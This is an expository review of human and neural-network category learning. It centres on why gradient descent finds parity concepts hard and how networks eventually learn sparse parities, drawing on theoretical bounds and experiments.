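More layers might also give a network some selective attention without anyone building it in. Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, tested this with rectangles that vary in height and in the position of a line inside them. In a *filtration* task, only one of these measurements determines the category, while in a *condensation* task both do. People learn filtration faster. A network with one hidden layer learned the two tasks at the same rate, but one with an extra hidden layer of three neurons learned filtration faster than condensation. The deeper network was much slower overall, taking 2,000 trials rather than 50.

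When Hanson and colleagues replaced the rectangles with images of faces, the network with one hidden layer again learned filtration faster than condensation. This is weaker evidence of attention, because the condensation categories overlapped more, which would slow down almost any learner. Each filtration category contained variations of a single face, while each condensation category mixed variations of two faces. None of these experiments included XOR, and a straight diagonal line separates the categories in the condensation task with rectangles. The experiments suggest that depth can help a network ignore an irrelevant feature, but not that depth alone would move Type II ahead of Type IV.

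### All the concepts with four features

Six types are a small sample. In *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, Carcassi and Szymanik (2022) trained networks on all 65,536 concepts that four features allow, with 25 networks for each concept, or more than 1.6 million in total. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons and made 400 passes through its examples. They measured a concept's difficulty by the average loss over all of training, so a concept counted as easier if the loss fell sooner.

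Carcassi and Szymanik compared how hard each concept was for the networks with the length of its shortest formula. Formula length depends on the available operators, so they tried different sets drawn from nine operators: AND, OR, NOT, "if … then", the negations of AND, OR and "if … then", the biconditional, and XOR. There are 512 ways to choose a set from these nine, and 468 of the sets can express every concept. Some of these always give the same formula lengths as others, which left 358 distinct languages. For each language, they ranked the concepts by formula length and by difficulty for the networks, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

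The correlation was positive for all 358 languages but ranged from 0.22 to 0.77, depending mostly on whether the language included XOR or the biconditional. When Carcassi and Szymanik ranked the languages from highest to lowest correlation, the correlation dropped sharply after about 200 languages, where the first one with either operator appeared. These operators give parity and related concepts very short formulas, but those concepts were still hard for the networks to learn. A language without the operators therefore predicts much better which concepts a network will find difficult.

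Languages with more operators also tended to give higher correlations. Carcassi and Szymanik suggest that this may be partly an artifact. With more operators, even complex concepts have fairly short formulas, so more concepts tie for the same length.

We can't conclude from this result that people and networks find the same concepts hard, even though Feldman found that people have more trouble with concepts that have longer formulas. Carcassi and Szymanik had no human data, and particular concepts can be exceptions even when the overall correlation is high. The six types, with an irrelevant fourth feature added, make up only 252 of the 65,536 concepts, or 0.4%, so networks could reverse the order of Types II and IV with almost no effect on the correlation. For these two types, formula length in AND, OR and NOT predicts the human order, not the one we would expect from a plain network.

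The networks also trained on all 16 possible objects, so the results show how quickly they learn a concept from every example, not how they generalize when some examples are missing.

### One rule and two exceptions

People and plain networks agree much better on Type V, in which one feature correctly classifies six of the eight objects and the other two are exceptions. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, taught this type to 207 people using cartoon bugs that differ in their wings, antennae and body pattern. They call the category a family resemblance in their methods section, but it is not the majority rule.

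Each person completed 240 trials, split into five blocks, in one of three orders. In one group, exceptions made up 25% of every block. In another, they rose from none in the first block to 50% in the last, and in the third they fell from 50% to none. All three groups saw each bug equally often overall. Afterwards, everyone classified each bug twice without feedback.

Rubruck and colleagues also trained a network for each person on that person's exact sequence of trials. The networks had one hidden layer of 32 neurons, with very small starting weights and random noise added to the hidden neurons. To infer which strategy each person or network was using, the researchers compared the answers in each block with ten possible strategies, such as following the rule alone, following the rule with its exceptions, using a different feature, or guessing. The table shows the strategies in the final test.

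| Order of presentation | People: rule with exceptions | Networks: rule with exceptions | People: rule alone | Networks: rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions increase | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Exceptions decrease | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

People and networks both tended to learn the rule first. With the constant mix, 47.6% of people were following the rule alone in the third block, and 25.4% had also learned the exceptions. In the first block, people classified 44% of the exceptions correctly, which is worse than guessing, as we would expect if many of them were applying the rule to every bug. The networks' accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44% around trial 70.

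When exceptions increased gradually, the share of people who followed the rule with its exceptions grew from 6.9% in the second block to 70.8% in the fifth. (The order of examples also affects how networks learn long parities.)

Part of this match comes from tuning. Rubruck and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and noise, and kept the one that best reproduced people's average accuracy. They also assumed that 30% of the networks' responses were random guesses. But they used the same settings for all three orders, and a gradual increase in exceptions improved the networks' accuracy on them in 34 of the 35 combinations. Tuning is therefore unlikely to have produced the effect.

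One difference between people and networks was that gradually increasing the exceptions also improved people's accuracy on ordinary bugs, but slightly reduced the networks' accuracy on them. The networks' accuracy fell because of what they had seen last. An extra block with the constant mix removed this loss and preserved most of the improvement on exceptions. It also removed the harm that decreasing the exceptions had done to the networks.

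Rubruck and colleagues explain the benefit of introducing exceptions gradually by what happens in the hidden layer. Each bug produces a pattern of activity across the 32 neurons, which we can treat as a point in space. A network that starts from small weights first learns whatever explains most of the labels, here the rule. After 48 trials, the points for the eight bugs lie almost on a straight line, with the exceptions on the wrong side. The features that would identify the exceptions now produce hardly any activity, so changing the weights attached to them hardly changes the loss, and gradient descent adjusts those weights slowly. A growing share of exceptions helps the network recover those features.

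The researchers measured this *compression* with the *participation ratio*, a measure of how many directions the points spread out in. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the points along one direction. If all the points lie on a line, the ratio is 1. By the end of training it averaged 2.37 with gradually increasing exceptions and 2.27 with the constant mix. The difference is small, but across all 207 networks the ratio correlated strongly (0.70) with accuracy on the exceptions.

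If compression is the obstacle, introducing exceptions gradually should help most when a network starts more compressed. To test this, Rubruck and colleagues trained 1,027 new networks on either a single-feature rule or XOR before teaching them Type V. The networks trained on the single-feature rule were more compressed, with a participation ratio of 1.09, compared with 2.93 after XOR. Introducing exceptions gradually, rather than in a constant mix, raised accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 percentage points in the single-feature group and 1.8 in the XOR group. When the hidden layer was fixed, the benefit was the same after both kinds of earlier training. That supports the explanation, but the networks with a fixed layer also started from much larger weights, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of fixing the layer.

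The experiment gave similar results with 1,027 people. After learning a single-feature rule, 41.7% of those who then saw a constant mix were following the rule with its exceptions by the last block, compared with 78.8% of those who saw exceptions increase. After learning XOR, the figures were 51.4% and 73.4%. The researchers could not observe compression in people directly, so they inferred it from reaction times, assuming that people slow down when a feature they are attending to changes from one trial to the next. Those who seemed to attend most selectively to the relevant feature during the earlier task benefited more when exceptions increased gradually.

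### Networks with human-like experience

People come to an experiment with years of practice at sorting things, while most networks start from random weights. *Meta-learning* gives a network some comparable experience by training it on thousands of categories, so that it learns how to learn new ones. Researchers then fix its weights and show it labelled examples from a new category as part of its input.

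In *Human-like Category Learning by Injecting Ecological Priors from Large Language Models* (2024), Jagadish, Coda-Forno and colleagues used the language model Claude 2 to generate about 10,000 realistic classification tasks. One task is to classify foods as healthy or unhealthy from their sodium, fat and protein. In most of the tasks, as in a collection of real datasets, a straight boundary separated the groups well. The researchers trained a small transformer on these tasks and called it ERMI, for "ecologically rational meta-learned inference".

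For comparison, researchers trained the same kind of network on tasks from three other sources. The first produced only categories that a straight boundary can separate. The second used randomly generated neural networks, whose small weights kept the categories close to linear. The third used an older statistical model of human learning that sorts objects into clusters. The 2025 paper gives the average error rates on the six types.

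| Learner | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% | 20.5% |
| ERMI (realistic tasks) | 5.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 8.9% | 11.7% |
| Trained on straight-cut tasks | 6.9% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 14.3% | 28.8% | 42.0% |
| Trained on tasks from random networks | 1.7% | 34.1% | 15.3% | 2.3% | 23.7% | 39.8% |
| Trained on tasks from the clustering model | 13.3% | 22.2% | 19.0% | 17.2% | 21.3% | 33.6% |

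ERMI's error rates are the closest to people's, mainly because Type II is much easier for it than for the other networks. But its average error rates don't support Jagadish and colleagues' claim that the types are difficult for it in the same order as for people. ERMI made slightly more errors on Type II (8.91%) than on Type V (8.88%), III or IV. These differences are tiny and come from only 50 simulated runs per type, but people made about half as many errors on Type II as on the other three.

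For all four networks, the order from easiest to hardest is I, IV, III, V, II, VI, which matches the order of noise stability. Realistic experience brought the error rates closer together without changing the order. Type II was also harder than Types III, IV and V for Claude 2 itself, which Jagadish and colleagues tested by describing the objects in words.

ERMI did better at predicting individual choices. In data from 96 adults who learned Types I to IV, it was the best of eight models for an estimated 43% of people, just ahead of the clustering model at 41%. ERMI learned much faster than people, reaching its final level after four blocks while most people were still improving.

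Training networks on logical rules may be a better way to produce the human order. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024), Ioana Marinescu, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths trained a network on concepts drawn from a distribution that favors short logical formulas. Its answers closely matched those of people who had learned logical concepts from a few examples. Type II (XOR) has a shorter formula than Type IV, so this kind of training should also favor Type II.

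People, monkeys and all four of the networks in the table found a single relevant feature easiest. The networks, like people, found three-way parity hardest. XOR's place in the order varies, and it depends on the learner's circumstances as much as on whether the learner is a person or a network. People learn XOR before family resemblance when the features are obvious and they are trying to find a rule, but lose much or all of this advantage when either condition is missing. ALCOVE gets the advantage from attention values shared by all its hidden neurons. A network without something similar has to learn which features matter while it is also learning how they combine.

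## Why does gradient descent get so little help from parity?

Gradient descent adjusts each weight using only the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, averaged over the training examples. These averages move the weights in a useful direction from the first step when the rule is majority, but nearly all of them are close to zero when the rule is parity.

### The first step of training

Take a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a total, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where b is an adjustable constant called the *bias*. The neuron outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This kind of neuron is called a *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. The network multiplies each hidden neuron's output by an output weight, u, and adds up the results.

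*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) defines the loss as the negative of the average product of the label y and the network's output. This loss falls as the outputs come to match the labels in sign. Squared error gives almost the same slopes at the start of training, while the outputs are still near zero.

Now increase the weight from feature i to one hidden neuron very slightly. For examples where the neuron is off, nothing changes. Where it is on, the output changes in proportion to u·xᵢ. The slope of the loss is therefore

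−u × average(y · xᵢ · g),

where g is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way, in proportion to u × average(y · xᵢ · g).

For the majority of 21 features, each feature agrees with the label on 58.8% of inputs, so the average of y · xᵢ is 0.588 − 0.412 = 0.176. Including g halves this average to 0.088 if all the biases are zero. Each input can be paired with its opposite, in which every feature is reversed. The label and xᵢ both reverse, so y · xᵢ is the same for both inputs. The neuron's total changes sign, so the neuron is on for exactly one of them.

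This is true for every feature and every hidden neuron, whatever the random starting weights. If a neuron's output weight is positive, all 21 of its input weights increase, so it responds more to inputs with many features. If the output weight is negative, they all decrease, so the neuron responds more to inputs with few features, and its response counts against membership. Both changes bring the network closer to computing majority.

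For parity, y is the product of the k relevant features. Multiplying y by a relevant feature xᵢ cancels xᵢ, because xᵢ² = 1. With four relevant features, y · x₁ = x₂x₃x₄. The slope for a relevant feature is therefore large only if the neuron's on-off pattern already closely matches the parity of the other k − 1 relevant features.

In XOR, only one other feature is left after the cancellation, and the output of a neuron with random weights correlates to some extent with each individual feature. So XOR produces a usable signal, which fits the finding by Rumelhart and colleagues that almost all their networks learned it. If k is odd and at least three, and the biases start at zero, then by the pairing argument the first slope is exactly zero for every input weight. Only the biases receive a signal, which is weak.

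The table gives typical slope sizes for even k, calculated from a formula in Shoshani and Shamir's proof. The calculation assumes random starting weights, zero biases, an output weight of 1 and, for the parities, 100 features in total. The last column shows how many examples a single slope must be averaged over before the sampling error is as small as the signal.

| Rule | Slope for a relevant feature | Slope for an irrelevant feature | Examples needed |
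|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 101 features | 0.04 | none are irrelevant | about 300 |
| XOR of 2 features | 0.04 | 0.0004 | about 300 |
| Parity of 4 features | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | about 3 million |
| Parity of 6 features | 0.00001 | 0.0000007 | about 3 billion |

XOR and majority have slopes of the same size here, but majority has 101 per neuron, all pointing the right way. In XOR, only two slopes per neuron carry the signal, and their signs depend on the neuron's random starting weights. Each additional pair of relevant features makes the signal for parity tens or hundreds of times weaker.

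These are slopes at the start. Later ones can be larger, and networks do learn some sparse parities, as the next section describes.

### No credit for being nearly right

Guesses close to the right parity do no better than other wrong guesses, so a learner cannot make gradual progress by finding closer ones. Suppose the answer is x₁x₂x₃ and the guess is x₁x₂x₄, which has two of the three features right. The product of the two is x₃x₄, because the shared features cancel. This product is +1 for half of all inputs and −1 for the other half, so the guess agrees with the answer exactly 50% of the time. The same is true of any two different parities, because at least one feature is always left over after the shared ones cancel.

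A guess that has two of the three features right does much better with majority than with parity. The majority of features 1, 2 and 3 agrees with the majority of features 1, 2 and 4 on 75% of inputs. Features 1 and 2 have the same value half the time, and then the two rules always agree. They also agree on half of the remaining inputs.

The cancellation gives exactly 50% accuracy only if features are independent and each is present half the time. In the earlier example, where features were independent and each was present 90% of the time, one feature predicted XOR with 90% accuracy. That accuracy falls as the parity includes more features, to 82% for three and 57% for ten.

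### How much an average can reveal

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced a model of learners that have no access to individual examples. In each *statistical query*, the learner chooses any function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data, accurate to within a fixed tolerance, τ. Kearns used the model to design learners that can cope with wrong labels. In the same work, published in full in 1998, he proved that any learner limited to statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to learn parities. By 1994, Avrim Blum and colleagues had extended the argument to any large collection of concepts that are nearly uncorrelated with one another.

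The proof for parity has four steps.

1. Any query can be written as a(x) + b(x)·y, because the label has only two values. The average of a(x) is the same whatever the target is, so only the average of b(x)·y, the correlation between b and the target, tells the learner anything.
2. The function b has its own polynomial, and its correlation with each parity is one of the coefficients. The squares of all the coefficients add up to at most 1, because b stays between −1 and 1.
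3. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation larger than τ with b. For every other parity, "the average of a(x)" is an acceptable reply to the query.
4. If the learner always gets that reply, each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With M candidates, it takes at least (M − 1)τ² queries to get down to one.

Suppose three of 50 features are relevant, which gives 19,600 possible sets. Each correctly labeled example rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so 15 examples could in principle be enough, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768. With 25 random examples, the chance that any wrong candidate still fits is below 0.1%.

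Averages are far less efficient. With a tolerance of 0.5, each query rules out at most four candidates, so the learner needs at least 4,900 queries. A tolerance of 0.1 reduces that minimum to 196, but estimating an average that precisely takes about 100 examples rather than four. Either way, multiplying the number of queries by the number of examples per query gives about 19,600, the number of candidates. If ten features out of 50 are relevant, the number of examples needed in principle rises only from 15 to 34, while the number of candidates rises to 10.3 billion.

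The proof of this bound relies on no unproven assumptions. The bound also applies to gradient descent if the slopes contain small errors, because each slope is the average of some function of the input and label. But each training step computes a slope for every weight, so it counts as thousands or millions of queries. The bound therefore doesn't prevent a large network from learning which three of 50 features matter.

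### The gradient barely depends on the target

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) applied the same reasoning directly to gradients. Suppose the target is chosen at random from M uncorrelated concepts. They proved that, across these choices, the variance of the gradient at a given setting of the weights is at most G²/M, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights.

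With squared error, the gradient has two parts. One depends only on the network, and the other is the correlation between the target and the output's response to each weight. By the second step of the proof above, the squares of these correlations sum to at most G² over all M targets, so the average per target is at most G²/M. With three relevant features out of 50, the gradient typically differs from its average over all targets by no more than G/140. If the relevant features could be any subset of 30 features, there are 2³⁰ targets and the typical difference is at most G/32,768.

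This holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, including those the network reaches later in training. A larger network usually has a larger G, but each additional feature doubles the number of possible parities.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on randomly chosen parities. Each network had one hidden layer with ten times as many neurons as features, which is more than enough to represent any parity. Learning slowed as they added features, and at around 30 features the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

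That failure comes much earlier than the query bound requires. A network of this kind with 30 features has about 9,600 weights. If each slope had a tolerance of 0.01, the bound would allow it to identify the right parity after about 11 steps. It probably fails because the slopes it uses as queries correlate mostly with products of a few features and hardly at all with long products, as the table showed.

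In another experiment, the researchers tested how much it helps to teach a network the parts of a parity problem. Each input was a set of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the parity of the slopes. One network learned only from this final label, while another also received the correct slope for each image. The first learned much more slowly, and with larger k it made no progress, even though the researchers gave it 20,000 training steps and the other only 2,500. Recognizing the slope of a single line is an ordinary image-recognition problem, but the final label gives the network almost no information about that slope until it can already recognize the slopes of the other lines.

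A small variance does not by itself prove that training must fail, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also assume that every gradient contains a small, arbitrary error. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that this result leaves open whether *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual form of training, can learn parity. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses one example or a small batch. A gradient from a single example can reveal that example's label exactly, and a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity from a list of such gradients. According to Shoshani and Shamir, later work showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn any parity if the network's architecture and starting weights are contrived to make training carry out a general-purpose computation. Nobody would choose such a network for another purpose, but because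 it exists, no theorem can show that stochastic gradient descent fails to learn parity on every network.

### When there is only one candidate

These arguments apply only when the target could be any of many parities. They don't cover the parity of all n features, because there is only one such rule and an algorithm could give it as its answer every time. Yet this parity is about as hard for ordinary networks to learn as the others.

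Emmanuel Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera made some progress in 2022 using symmetry. If a training method treats all n features alike, every parity of k features is equally hard for it to learn, so a method that could learn one could learn them all. That is impossible when there are very many such parities, as there are when k is half of n. The argument doesn't show that parity is hard to learn when k equals n, because then there is only one.

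Shoshani and Shamir proved a result for each fixed parity, including the parity of all the features. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, the loss described above, and inputs in which every combination of features is equally likely. The starting weights are random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each of T training steps follows the exact gradient over all possible inputs, with step size η, and then adds random noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight. The theorem requires that

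- n is at least 30;
- k is at least 72 ln(6mnσ);
- k is at least 72 ln(5mnσ²(T + 1)).

On this loss, a perfect network scores −1 and one that always outputs zero scores 0. The theorem states that the final loss is within e^(−k/18) of zero, with a probability of at least

1 − (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2) e^(−k/18).

The proof starts from the fact that a neuron's on-off pattern is a weighted majority vote of the features. Shoshani and Shamir show that, for random weights, the squared correlation between such a vote and the parity of k features averages less than 6e^(−k/4). The slopes are therefore tiny for almost all settings of the weights.

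Some weight settings do give large gradients. For example, a neuron with equal weights on all 21 features computes ordinary majority, which has 3% of its weight on the product of all 21, so a network that reached such a setting would get a strong signal. The second half of the proof shows that training almost never reaches these settings. Where the gradient is tiny, the noise is much larger, and the weights wander as if there were no gradient. The regions with large gradients are so small that random wandering is very unlikely to reach them in T steps.

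The theorem's conditions are hard to meet. For the parity of all the features, with 1,000 steps, σ = 1/√n and k + 1 hidden neurons (enough to represent the rule), they require about 1,120 features. The networks in the 2017 experiment were already failing on random parities at 30. A smaller σ lowers the requirement, but below about 125 features the probability formula gives no guarantee for 1,000 steps. The noise is also much stronger than in ordinary training. Over 1,000 steps, the noise alone would typically move each weight by about 32 times its starting size. The theorem explains why the difficulty grows exponentially with k, but it doesn't predict the number of features at which a real network will fail.

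Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result for squared error, but only for a single ReLU neuron. When k is even and at least four, some setting of the neuron's weights reduces the loss from 1 to at most 1 − 1/(8k²), but training almost certainly leaves the loss exponentially close to 1, as long as k is large enough compared with the logarithms of the other quantities. Hidden layers with squared error remain an open problem, as does stochastic gradient descent. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that parity is hard for an extremely broad class of architectures, though there must be exceptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention one, a suitable recurrent network that reads the features one at a time and can learn the parity of all of them.

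### Solving parity with algebra

None of this makes parity a hard problem for computers in general. A method from school algebra solves it quickly. Code each feature as 1 or 0, use arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, and let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Every example is then an equation. Suppose there are three features and these examples:

| Example | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
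| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

Adding the first equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₂ and leaves s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. The answer is the parity of features 1 and 3.

This method, called *Gaussian elimination*, needs slightly more than n random examples to find a parity on n features. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications*, a 2026 paper, gives the method's running time as proportional to the number of examples times n². For 50 features and about 50 examples, that is on the order of 125,000 basic operations, whether three features are relevant or all 50. The obstacle described in this section therefore comes from learning through averages, because averaging destroys the information that elimination uses when it combines individual examples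 exactly.

A major advantage of learning through averages, though, is that wrong labels do little harm. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the correlation between each feature and the majority of 21 falls from 0.176 to 0.141, and gradient descent still moves the weights in the right direction. Elimination breaks down because adding two equations also combines their errors. With 50 features, a typical solution combines about 25 equations, and if each is wrong 10% of the time, their sum is wrong 49.8% of the time.

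One remedy for noisy labels is to pick as many random examples as there are features, solve the equations as if all their labels were correct, and test the answer on other examples. With 50 features and 10% of labels wrong, this takes about 200 attempts on average. With 500 features, it takes more than 10²².

### Is noisy parity hard for every method?

*Learning parity with noise* means finding a randomly chosen parity when a fixed share of the labels is wrong. Researchers generally believe that no efficient algorithm of any kind can do this. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the belief precisely: no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can find the parity with constant probability once n is large. This is a conjecture, unlike the statistical query bound, and some public-key encryption depends on it.

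The main evidence that learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard is that decades of attempts have produced only slow algorithms. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the best ones. One takes about 2^(n/log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and needs a similar number of examples. That is only a little faster than trying all 2ⁿ parities. Others need fewer examples but take longer.

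Cryptographers want to show that solving random cases of noisy parity is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of some established problem. They have shown this for a related problem based on lattices, but Aggarwal and colleagues describe the existing results for noisy parity as much more limited. Their paper extends these results to the low noise levels that public-key encryption needs by assuming that two decoding tasks are hard at the same time. To their knowledge, nobody has studied this assumption independently.

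In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm does not speed up hard problems in general. The statistical query bound never relied on the hypothesis. The hardness of noisy parity is a separate conjecture, and the best known algorithm for that problem was already slightly faster than exponential. But several long-standing conjectures were refuted within weeks of one another, including one about finding three numbers that add up to zero, and *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that results that don't depend on conjectures have become more important.

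Researchers so far still seem confident that noisy parity is hard. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) still bases public-key encryption partly on a close variant of the problem, in which each equation involves only a few unknowns. It offers proofs that certain restricted methods fail as evidence that this variant is hard.

Neural networks can even have an advantage on noisy parity when there are few features and severe noise. Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) designed two-layer networks that outperformed standard algorithms under these conditions. On one of their test cases, with 26 features and labels that were wrong 49.8% of the time, a standard method that guesses which examples have correct labels and then uses elimination had taken 3.12 days on 64 processor cores. With so much noise, a single example carries almost no information, so every method has to combine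 a great many of them.

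## How do networks learn parity when they succeed?

When a parity depends on only a few features, the gradient towards it is weak but not zero. Ordinary training can accumulate this signal over many steps until the network finds the rule. Training time depends on the number of relevant features, and changing the data can greatly shorten it.

### XOR among many irrelevant features

The easiest case is the XOR of two features hidden among n. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can learn this rule by stochastic gradient descent. The number of examples it needs is proportional to n times a power of log n.

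We can follow the proof's first phase in a single hidden neuron. Suppose its output weight is positive, so it should respond when the two relevant features differ, which requires its weights on them, w₁ and w₂, to have opposite signs. The label is −x₁x₂, so the push on w₁ is proportional to the average of −x₂ over the inputs that switch the neuron on. The neuron is on slightly more often when x₂ has the same sign as w₂, which makes this average proportional to −w₂. Likewise, the push on w₂ is proportional to −w₁. The difference w₁ − w₂ therefore grows in proportion to its size, while the sum w₁ + w₂ shrinks at the same rate.

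Suppose the weights start at 0.10 and 0.04, and each step subtracts a tenth of each weight from the other. After 30 steps they are about 0.53 and −0.52. The second weight started with the wrong sign, but it became negative because the difference between the weights grew about 17-fold while their sum shrank almost to zero.

At the start, the useful part of a neuron's weights is only about 1/√n of the total. Because it grows exponentially, it overtakes the rest after a number of steps proportional to log n. In the second phase, the output weights of the successful neurons also grow, which makes their input weights grow faster. These neurons soon dominate the network, so it doesn't matter that many others have learned nothing.

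Some theories of neural networks assume that the weights hardly move from their starting values, so training only reweights a fixed set of features. This method, known as the *neural tangent kernel*, needs about n² examples to learn XOR with n input features. With 100 input features there are 4,950 pairs, and a fixed-feature method has to estimate a separate coefficient for each pair, whereas Glasgow's network turns its neurons towards the right one. The comparison only covers growth rates, because Glasgow's theorem holds only for large enough n and doesn't specify the power of log n. The theorem also assumes that every training step uses a batch of more than n fresh examples.

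### A flat loss and a growing signal

When parity depends on more than two features, training usually seems to be failing until shortly before it succeeds. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the parity of two, three or four features out of 10, 20 or 30. They used 15 network designs, three loss functions, three kinds of random starting weights and batches of between 1 and 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates produced perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs. Transformers and the narrowest possible networks also learned these parities, but only with batches of 16 or more.

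In most of the designs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly. This could mean that training wanders at random until it happens to hit the answer, but Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject that explanation:

- A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately. None of a million training runs did.
- Runs that started from the same weights but saw different examples took similar amounts of time, so the starting weights mattered more than luck during training.
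- Training time grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the architecture. A blind search through weights would take a time exponential in n, however few features were relevant.

The network instead learns from the difference in slopes described in the previous section. For the parity of four features out of 100, the typical slope was 0.0004 for a relevant feature and 0.00001 for an irrelevant one, a difference Barak and colleagues call a *Fourier gap*. If the slopes stayed the same during training, the signal in a relevant weight would grow in proportion to the number of examples, while the noise would grow only with the square root of that number. The signal would match the noise after the three million examples given earlier and be about three times as large as the noise after 30 million.

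Barak and colleagues tracked this progress by measuring how far the fastest-moving weight had travelled from its starting value. It moved steadily farther than random noise would have carried it, even while the loss was flat. Networks also learned parity when some labels were wrong, sometimes reaching perfect accuracy, which is evidence that they were not carrying out Gaussian elimination.

To show why accuracy lags so far behind, Barak and colleagues analyzed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together. Each sum covers a separate group of features, and one feature in each group is relevant. With exact slopes, the irrelevant weights never change, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. The table shows the results of their equations for four groups of 100 features when every weight starts at 1.

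| Share of training time used | Relevant weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 50.0% |
| 75% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 50.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.75% | 20 | 92% |

Two things delay the visible improvement. First, the relevant weights amplify one another's growth, so they grow slowly at first and very quickly at the end. Second, each sum also contains 99 irrelevant features, whose combined effect is typically about 10, so a relevant weight of 2 is almost never large enough to determine the sign of the sum.

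However, in wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the start rather than staying flat.

The theory doesn't yet explain all the experimental results. For ordinary ReLU networks, Barak and colleagues' proof of success requires batches of more than nᵏ examples and special starting weights, although batches of a single example worked in practice. The scaling law also breaks down at larger n, where training time grew faster than the small cases predicted, possibly because the weights drift before the signal is clear, which changes the slopes.

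A favorable loss landscape also does not guarantee quick learning. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of all n features in a tree-shaped model that combines them two at a time. Its main theorem rules out a class of bad local minima, the kind in which two of the early XOR networks got stuck. But from one half-learned state, every downhill path has order at least n/2, so it starts out almost perfectly flat.

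### Data, width, time and luck

A network with too few weights, training steps or examples can sometimes make up for it with more of the others. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) shows this by rewriting the statistical query bound. For gradient descent to succeed, the number of weights times the number of steps times the number of examples must be at least about half the number of candidate parities, multiplied by the probability of success. There are 3.9 million ways to choose four features out of 100, so a 50% chance of success requires a product of about one million. As before, a real network needs far more than this minimum.

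Edelman and colleagues proved that networks can make such exchanges if each hidden neuron starts with weights of 1 on s random features and 0 on the rest. With n = 100, k = 4 and s = 20, about one neuron in 800 starts with all four relevant features among its 20. Such a neuron has to distinguish the relevant features from only 16 others, so the number of examples it needs scales with 20³ rather than 100³, which is 125 times fewer. A wide network is likely to contain some of these neurons, so it can learn from less data.

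They then trained about 200,000 networks, with between 10 and 100,000 hidden neurons, on between 100 and one million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and training steps. Starting each neuron with only two non-zero weights worked best. In narrower networks, more data sometimes lowered the chance of success.

Barak and colleagues had found much less benefit from width. They tried networks with up to three million hidden neurons, and beyond a certain width, training got no faster. But their networks received fresh examples at every step, so data was never scarce. Width seems to matter most when data is so limited that only the neurons with the most favorable random starting weights can learn from it.

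When they trained networks on a small, fixed set of examples, both groups observed *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly long before it starts to answer new ones correctly. Sparse parity has become a standard test for this delay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) studies it with three relevant features out of 40. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) tests a training method meant to shorten the delay, using two to four relevant features out of 50 to 400.

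There is some evidence that these results extend beyond parity. Edelman and colleagues tried wide networks with sparse starting weights on 16 real classification tasks with numerical features, where methods based on decision trees usually beat neural networks. Greater width nearly always helped, and sparse starting weights sometimes helped. On some tasks, the best networks beat a well-tuned random forest, a popular tree-based method. Edelman and colleagues describe these comparisons as preliminary.

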